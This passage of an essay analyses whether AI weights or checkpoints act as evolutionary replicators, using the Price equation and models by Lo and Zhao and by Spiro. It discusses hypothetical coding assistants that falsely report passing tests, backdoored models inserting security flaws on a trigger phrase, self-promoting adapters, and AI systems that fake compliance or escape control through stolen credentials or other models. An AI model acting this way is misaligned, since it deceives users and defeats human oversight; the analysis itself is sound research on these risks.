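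If AI systems did begin to reproduce without people, Boudry would agree that blind selection could make them selfish. He expects a long arms race, as with computer viruses, rather than a final victory for the escaped systems. Selfish-replicator talk should be most useful in this scenario, by his own standard, yet the replicators might not be weights. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a letter to *PNAS* about the same debate, propose that regulators ask of each system, "Can this system become a lineage?" Their checklist covers the following:

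- whether the system can copy itself or start new instances;
- whether its prompts, memories, tools, code or adapters persist from one version to the next;
- what introduces variation;
- what selects among the variants;
- what access it has to browsers, cloud computing and other outside resources.

An agent that passed improved instructions to its copies could satisfy the second item even if every copy used identical weights. One such lineage could outcompete and replace another that used the same weights. This would not make any weight pattern more common relative to its rivals, because both lineages would have the same pattern.

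### Do deployed models have a stake?

Boudry argues that the genes of a moth whose wings deceive birds have "interests", even though neither the moth nor its genes know about the deception. His reason is that there is "a real feedback loop of differential replication across generations". The better the wings deceive, the more common the genes become. He sees no such loop for a deployed language model, because its future spread does not depend on how well it deceives people.

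This describes a single running instance well, but it is often false of a checkpoint. Rana and Singh list benchmarks, user engagement and market performance among the pressures that can select AI systems, and a company can use all of these to decide which model to keep. Suppose a company offers two versions of a coding assistant for three months, then retires the one with fewer renewals and builds several new models from the other. If it retired one without building on the other, that would only be culling. The first version tells users when it can't fix a bug. The second reports that the tests passed when they didn't, and few customers check. If the second wins more renewals for this reason, its deception partly explains why it has descendants.

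Boudry's own account of AI companies implies a feedback loop too. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry wrote that deception seems to reduce a model's fitness, because companies retrain their models and select against it in later releases. If so, a model's future does depend on what it does. It may depend on how well the model deceives, since companies can select only against the deception they detect. Suppose that 40 of 100 candidate models deceive their testers, who catch and reject 30 of them. The share of deceivers falls from 40 percent to 14 percent (10 of 70), so domestication works as Boudry says it does. But all 10 remaining deceivers can escape detection, whereas only a quarter of the original 40 could.

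The number of generations gives him a better defense. He thinks a desire for self-preservation would have to come from direct programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection. A company that chose among candidates four times a year would complete only 20 rounds in five years. Twenty rounds are enough to spread a trait that already exists. If one candidate in ten has it, and models with the trait leave twice as many descendants as the others, 78 percent will have it after five rounds. But 20 rounds are probably too few to build a complex drive from small accidental changes. Training can produce complicated behavior without any selection among models, however, so selection may only have to choose among behaviors that training has already produced.

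So Boudry is wrong to deny that deployed models can be part of a feedback loop, but this does not show that AI traits evolve for the benefit of weights. Suppose the company retires both assistants and trains a new model from scratch on the second one's conversations, because customers rated them highly. The new model learns to report false test results. Customers' responses to the deception have helped it persist, just as birds' responses affect whether the moth's wing pattern persists, but the old weights are no longer used. A company may also keep the standing instructions that won the most renewals and use them with a different model. If a feedback loop is enough to give something interests, then instructions and habits have interests as well as weights, and a model's behavior might serve the instructions at the expense of the weights.

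Asking "who benefits?" could still help researchers find traits to investigate, as Dennett and Queller would expect. Someone who imagined weights as schemers might suspect that a coding assistant would come to write programs that only its own descendants could easily maintain. Switching would then be expensive for customers, and the checkpoint would have more descendants. But the company also profits when switching is expensive, so its managers may have chosen such models deliberately, and imagining the company as the schemer would have led to the same suspicion.

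To find out which explanation is right, a researcher could change how the company selects its models. The company would choose parents by their renewals in one group of candidates, as before, and at random in another. If the hard-to-maintain code became more common only in the first group, selection for renewals would be the likely cause. The researcher could also use interviews and internal records to find out whether the managers knew what they were selecting. This could establish what spread the trait and whether anyone intended it, without deciding whether the weights had benefited.

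## What weights explain that checkpoints and deployments do not

Suppose flattery becomes slightly more common among deployed models over a few months, and two analysts try to explain why. One counts the copies made of each weight file. The other records which checkpoints and deployments had successors and how closely the successors resembled them. If treating weights as replicators adds to the explanation, the first analyst should be able to answer a question that the second can't.

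### One rise in flattery, counted two ways

In 1970 George Price published an equation that separates selection from everything else that changes a population's average. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, describes it as very simple and very general, and researchers in many other fields now use it. In *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change* it has this form:

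Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*ᵢ/*w̄*, *zᵢ*) + E(*wᵢδᵢ*)/*w̄*

Applied to flattery, the symbols mean the following:

- *zᵢ* is the flattery score of checkpoint *i*, the fraction of its answers that flatter the user, and Δ*z̄* is the change in the population's average score;
- *wᵢ* is the checkpoint's growth, the number of deployments that succeed each of its current ones, and *w̄* is the average growth;
- *δᵢ* is the transmission bias, or how far the successors of checkpoint *i* score above or below it;
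- Cov is the covariance, which is positive when checkpoints with high scores also tend to grow faster, and E is an average over the population.

Take three checkpoints that share a market.

| Checkpoint | Share of deployments | Flattery score | Growth | Share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.3 |

The average score starts at 0.38. Average growth is exactly 1, so each new share is the old share multiplied by the checkpoint's growth. With the new shares and the old scores, the average is 0.44. The increase of 0.06 is the covariance term, the part due to selection. If every successor scores 0.05 lower than its predecessor, the second term is −0.05 and the new average is 0.39.

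This sum doesn't depend on how the company made the successors. It might have copied each weight file and added an instruction to praise less, fine-tuned each checkpoint, or distilled each checkpoint into a network with new weights. The result is 0.39 in every case, as long as the growth and the scores are the same.

An analyst who counts copies of weights can match this only when the company copied the files. If the company fine-tuned them, the analyst has to decide how much a file can change and still count as a copy. If it distilled all three, none of the old files were copied, so the analyst records three extinctions and three new arrivals while flattery rises from 0.38 to 0.39.

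The method of inheritance can still affect the size of the second term. Suppose the successors of A and B are exact copies that behave as before, but developers distill C into a smaller network that scores 0.2 lower. C's successors make up 0.3 of the new population, so the second term is −0.06. This cancels the effect of selection, and the average stays at 0.38. Someone who knew how the company made each successor might have expected C's to change the most.

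### When the Price equation is only bookkeeping

The Price equation doesn't yet prove the second analyst right, because it is an algebraic identity. It holds for any set of numbers, whether or not the trait affects success. If the names of checkpoints A, B and C had four, six and nine letters, and their successors kept those names, the average name length would grow from 5.6 letters to 6.1. The whole change would count as selection in the equation, even though nobody had chosen a model for its long name.

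The bookkeeping objection therefore applies to a count of checkpoints as much as to a count of genes. Flattery might covary positively with growth only because the flattering checkpoint was also the cheapest, and an average over two markets could hide opposite effects in each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Units and Levels of Selection* warn that covariances may not be a good way to establish causes, and add that Price himself had reservations about using his formalism in real cases.

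Biologists have better tools, such as contextual analysis, a form of regression that estimates how much of an individual's success is associated with its own traits and how much with its group's traits. An analyst of AI could use it to estimate how much of a system's success is associated with flattery rather than with price or market. The biologists Heisler and Damuth, whose method this is, cautioned that it cannot demonstrate causes by itself. Experiments are more convincing because the experimenter makes the change whose effect is being measured.

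Companies can run such experiments more easily than biologists can. They can serve checkpoint C to two randomly chosen groups of customers and add an instruction against flattery for one group. If growth is 1.5 with flattery and 1.1 without it, flattery accounts for much of C's success. Comparing weight files would not reveal this cause, because both groups use the same weights.

Gardner suggests that prediction is not the main use of Price's equation. We calculated the rise to 0.39 using growth figures and successors' scores that are only available afterwards. If growth rates stay the same and each new set of successors again scores 0.05 lower, the next average will be about 0.41. Justifying those assumptions requires a theory of why customers choose one deployment over another, which the equation doesn't contain.

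### What recent models count as individuals

Two mathematical models of AI evolution, published in November 2026 by Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao of MIT, show what researchers can explain without counting weight files. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* treats the individual as an instance, defined as a fixed amount of computing power, enough to run one copy of a reference model. A bigger model counts as several instances. Each instance inherits a policy, the probability that it does something useful for people instead of putting all its resources into replication. Instances with the same policy form a lineage, such as a model family or the models made with one training recipe.

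Their main result is that selection can favor helping people even though it slows a lineage's growth. In one of their simulations, an instance normally leaves two offspring, and helping reduces that number by a tenth. In 5 percent of generations, a failure strikes every instance at once, and people restore only those that have been helpful. A lineage that never helps grows fastest at first but disappears at the first failure. One that always helps multiplies by 1.8 in normal generations and loses no members in a failure, while one that helps half the time multiplies by 1.9 and loses half its members. The mixed lineage grows fastest over the long run, by about 78 percent per generation against 75 percent for the lineage that always helps.

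This advantage vanishes if people can't tell which instances were helpful. It also shrinks as AI systems become able to recover by themselves. Even when selection favors some helping, it may not favor enough to keep the human population from declining. Lo and Zhao tried 400,000 combinations of illustrative values, and selection favored enough helping to prevent a decline in 2.4 percent of them. They caution that this is not an estimate of how likely humans are to survive.

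Weights play only a small part in this argument, as one of several shared things whose failure can affect a whole lineage. Lo and Zhao write that lineages replicate through deployment and distillation, and distillation doesn't copy weights. Their calculations do assume that a lineage's policy passes on unchanged, so a defender of replicators could call the policy a replicator. But that replicator would consist of behavior, and different weights could produce the same policy.

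*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* examines how quickly a population recovers when its surroundings change. Individuals again belong to lineages with an inherited behavior, which here is the probability of choosing one of two actions. After the change, one action's success rate rises from 40 to 60 percent, and the fastest-growing lineage is the one that chooses that action 60 percent of the time. At the start, only one individual in 10,000 belongs to that lineage.

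Lo and Zhao compared three ways of adapting. In Darwinian evolution, every lineage keeps its behavior, so the population improves only as a rare lineage outgrows the rest. In Lamarckian evolution, individuals outside that lineage also learn, closing a tenth of the gap to the best behavior in each generation, and their offspring inherit the improvement. In agent-directed evolution, they first produce candidate changes to their behavior, called variants, and keep the best one before learning. Removing 99 percent of the loss in growth took an average of 145 generations with Darwinian evolution, 22 with Lamarckian evolution, and 6.2 with agent-directed evolution using a single variant.

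The slowest of these methods is Darwinian evolution, the one with perfectly faithful inheritance. In the Price equation, it works entirely through the covariance term, while the faster methods work mostly through transmission bias, because their offspring differ from their parents in a useful direction. Replicators therefore aren't what makes adaptation fast in this model. But the comparison favors learning, because Lo and Zhao assume that learning moves toward the right behavior.

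They also considered learning with a faulty test. Suppose the test rewards choosing the action 55 percent of the time instead of 60. The learners settle on 55, and producing more variants only gets them there sooner. The population can still recover because the rare lineage has kept the right behavior, but its advantage is now only about half a percent per generation. By their formula, the lineage would need roughly 1,800 generations to draw level with the learners. Faithful inheritance is valuable here because it preserves a behavior that the learners have trained away. A company could get the same benefit by keeping an old checkpoint, or the text and procedure that produced it.

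A third study, Spiro's *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* (2026), treats network designs, which contain no weights, as the things that evolve, and citations and reused code as the means of heredity. Spiro collected 935 experiments in which researchers removed or altered part of a design. Removing a whole component made performance worse in 68 percent of cases and better in 13 percent. In the viruses, animals and other organisms used for comparison, only 1 to 6 percent of mutations are beneficial. Spiro attributes the difference to researchers choosing changes they think might help.

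These experiments are weaker evidence about evolution than the title implies. Removing a part from a finished design shows how well the parts fit together, but not which designs had descendants, and Spiro concedes that other modular systems might give similar results. The study also lists fourteen features that different groups invented independently three to five times. Any account based on descent, including one that follows checkpoints, has trouble explaining how these features spread, because an independently invented feature becomes more common without passing from parent to child.

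### Why inheritance is so faithful

A defender of the weight-centered view could reply that these models take heredity for granted. Biologists measured the resemblance between parents and children long before they understood genes, and genes then explained things the measurements could not. For example, two healthy parents can have a child with sickle-cell anemia if each carries one copy of the sickle allele. On average, one in four of such a couple's children has the disease.

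Knowing about weights allows similar predictions. Suppose a model writes good code until a user types a rare phrase, and then inserts a security flaw. An analyst who judged inheritance by ordinary answers would not know about this habit or expect it in the next model. But if developers copied the weight file, the copy has the habit. If they distilled the model using ordinary answers, the new model probably lacks it, though subliminal learning makes this less certain when the two models share a base. If they fine-tuned a copy, the habit may or may not remain, and someone would have to test for it.

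This improves on an account that ignores how checkpoints got their traits. But a population-level account can include that information, just as a doctor can record both that a disease runs in a family and which gene causes it. The prediction about the hidden habit depends on somebody having copied the file, and calling the file a replicator adds no further prediction.

We also can't infer how faithful inheritance is in general from how faithfully files are copied. The transmission bias is zero for an exact copy running with the same software and instructions, but flattery can also persist through several releases through training text, in which case weights would explain only part of its persistence.

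### Why instances of one model behave alike

When many instances make the same mistake, the obvious explanation is that they have the same weights. The second analyst would say that they run the same checkpoint, which amounts to the same thing. The two explanations differ only for related checkpoints. Two fine-tuned models may share a fault because both kept the base model's weights, but an investigator with a family tree of checkpoints would also suspect the common ancestor.

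How much instances behave alike can affect what evolves. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, the lineage that helps people half the time does well only because its instances choose independently, so some have been helpful when a failure strikes. Lo and Zhao also considered lineages whose instances all make the same choice in each generation. Selection then favors always helping or never helping, and almost never a mixture of the two.

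With the same costs and failure rate as before, and people who recognize helpful instances perfectly, selection favors some helping among instances that choose independently until the lineage's own ability to restore instances reaches about 53 percent of people's ability. If the instances all act together, helping loses out at about 16 percent.

The weights don't determine which of these cases applies. A language model selects its words partly at random, so identical instances can make different choices, and different instructions can make those choices differ more. One scheduling program could also make models with unrelated weights act together. A researcher would have to study the deployments to find out how closely instances coordinate.

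Models can also make similar mistakes without sharing weights. Spiro describes a companion study in which GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made forecasts on 568 questions whose answers were already known. Although three different companies had trained these models, their errors had a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean a perfect match. Spiro thinks the models inherited human biases from their training text. Part of the correlation may come from events that would have surprised any forecaster. Still, the correlation is stronger than we would expect if only models with shared weights had faults in common.

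### Selection on parts of a model

Genes that spread while harming the animals that carry them are the best evidence for treating genes as a separate level of selection. An animal with two versions of a gene normally passes each version to half of its offspring. A *segregation distorter*, such as the t-allele in house mice, is a gene that is passed to more than half of them, for instance by damaging the sperm that lack it.

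Suppose a distorter gets into 90 percent of its carriers' offspring but reduces the number of those offspring by 20 percent. In an animal with ten offspring, an ordinary gene would reach an average of five. A carrier of the distorter would have only eight offspring, but the distorter would reach an average of 7.2 of them. While it is rare, the distorter therefore becomes about 1.44 times as common each generation, even though its carriers have fewer offspring.

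Suppose that 2 percent of animals have one copy of the distorter, so it makes up 1 percent of all copies of that gene. Carriers have fewer offspring, so the covariance term in the Price equation reduces the figure to about 0.8 percent. The transmission term then raises it to about 1.45 percent. An observer who looked only at whole animals would record selection against the distorter, followed by a bias in inheritance that more than makes up for it. By looking at the competing genes, we can see that the bias is itself a kind of selection among the sperm.

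Ågren notes that biologists have often regarded such genetic conflicts as the best evidence that the gene's point of view is useful. Most of the time, though, what helps an organism reproduce also helps its genes. Genetic conflicts also remain a minority interest. At a 2018 congress of about 2,700 evolutionary biologists, only six of the 78 symposia received fewer submissions than the one on genetic conflicts.

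This kind of conflict can't arise when developers copy whole weight files. If they make 300 copies of a file, every number in it gains 300 copies, so the pattern behind flattery and the pattern behind arithmetic spread equally. In this case, weight-level and checkpoint-level accounts give the same explanation.

Ågren points out that the whole mitochondrial genome counts as a single gene under Williams and Dawkins's definition, because sex doesn't break it up. The weight-centered view can likewise treat the whole weight file as the replicator, but that replicator is the same thing as the checkpoint.

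Fine-tuning can destroy one pattern and leave another intact, so some patterns will survive in more descendants than others. But it doesn't move a pattern into a lineage that lacks it. If models with a harmful pattern leave fewer successors, the pattern's share will fall, however well it resists further training. A segregation distorter can spread despite harming its carriers because sexual reproduction pairs it with an alternative allele that it can displace.

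Merging could provide such rivals. Suppose a merging program compares two models built on the same base and, for each block of weights, keeps the version that differs more from that base. A block with exaggerated changes might get into 90 percent of the merged models, even if it made them slightly worse. If they had 20 percent fewer descendants as a result, the block would spread at the same rate as the distorter. Simple averaging offers less opportunity for this because it dilutes a pattern instead of passing it on whole.

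Reusable adapters are a simpler possibility. Developers store an adapter in its own file and can attach it to different models that have the same base, so it can have more copies than any of them. If coding agents chose the adapters for new deployments, and one adapter made agents recommend it, that adapter could become common even if customers liked the resulting deployments less. A record of deployments would show a trait spreading through products that were losing customers, but somebody would have to look at the adapters to explain why.

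Both examples are hypothetical, but they indicate what evidence to look for. The spread of an adapter or a block of weights is not enough to support the weight-level account, because useful ones spread too. A researcher could collect merges in which only one parent had the block. If the merging program favored neither parent, about 100 of 200 merged models would keep the block, and 180 would be far more than expected by chance. The researcher would then compare how many descendants merged models with and without the block had in the same market. If the block got into far more than half of the merged models, but those models had fewer descendants than the others, the weight-level account would explain something that a count of checkpoints would not.

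The block might also spread because the program tends to keep it together with a useful neighbor. To check this, the researcher could put the block alone into new models and repeat the merges. If blocks spread only when they made models more successful, we would lose nothing by counting checkpoints instead of blocks.

A positive result would be the best support yet for Turtel's idea that the replicators are patterns inside models, but it wouldn't show that only weights can behave this way. A deployment's standing instructions might include a paragraph telling agents to copy it into any new instructions they write. The paragraph could then spread through deployments it harmed, without changing any model's weights.

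### What to guard when copying could escape control

A model that is missing from a list of active deployments can look extinct even though a backup could still restart its line. A botanist would make a similar mistake by counting only the growing plants in a field with living seeds in the soil. Stored weight files are like those seeds, so a population-level account has to include them to cover what might reproduce in the future.

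Stolen weights are more worrying because the owner can't recall a copy. This gives companies a strong reason to guard their weights, just as people guard passwords, but that reason follows from the claim that weights can be copied and doesn't require a theory of natural selection.

Evolution becomes relevant if some AI systems can gain by avoiding human control. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* includes a model in which people restrict the replication of systems they judge to be self-serving. A system can accept the restriction, comply by helping people, fake compliance, or escape by replicating through channels that people don't control. In Lo and Zhao's example, complying reduces a system's offspring by 10 percent, faking compliance by 15 percent, and escaping by 20 percent, and people misjudge one system in ten.

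Compliance does best only if the penalty is between about 12 and 56 percent of a system's offspring. If the penalty is smaller, systems do better by ignoring people. If it is larger, they do better by faking compliance, because honest systems are sometimes penalized by mistake and successful fakers never are.

We can use their formula to estimate what better security would achieve. If escaping put a system at a disadvantage of only 12 percent, the highest penalty that favored compliance would be about 22 percent. Raising that disadvantage to 15 percent would lift the limit to 56 percent, so people could punish bad behavior much more severely without driving systems to escape. Raising it further would make no difference, because faking would then be a less disadvantageous way to avoid the penalty than escaping, and the next improvement would have to come from better tests.

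Guarding weight files makes escape harder but leaves other routes open. An AI agent with stolen account details could start more instances through its provider's own service, without the weights leaving the provider's servers. It could also pass its instructions and saved notes to a different model. Outsiders could collect its answers and distill a similar model from them.

Counting copies of stolen weights is enough only while the thieves run the file unchanged. If they fine-tune it, investigators also need a family tree of checkpoints to find out which versions are leaving successors and what those versions can do.
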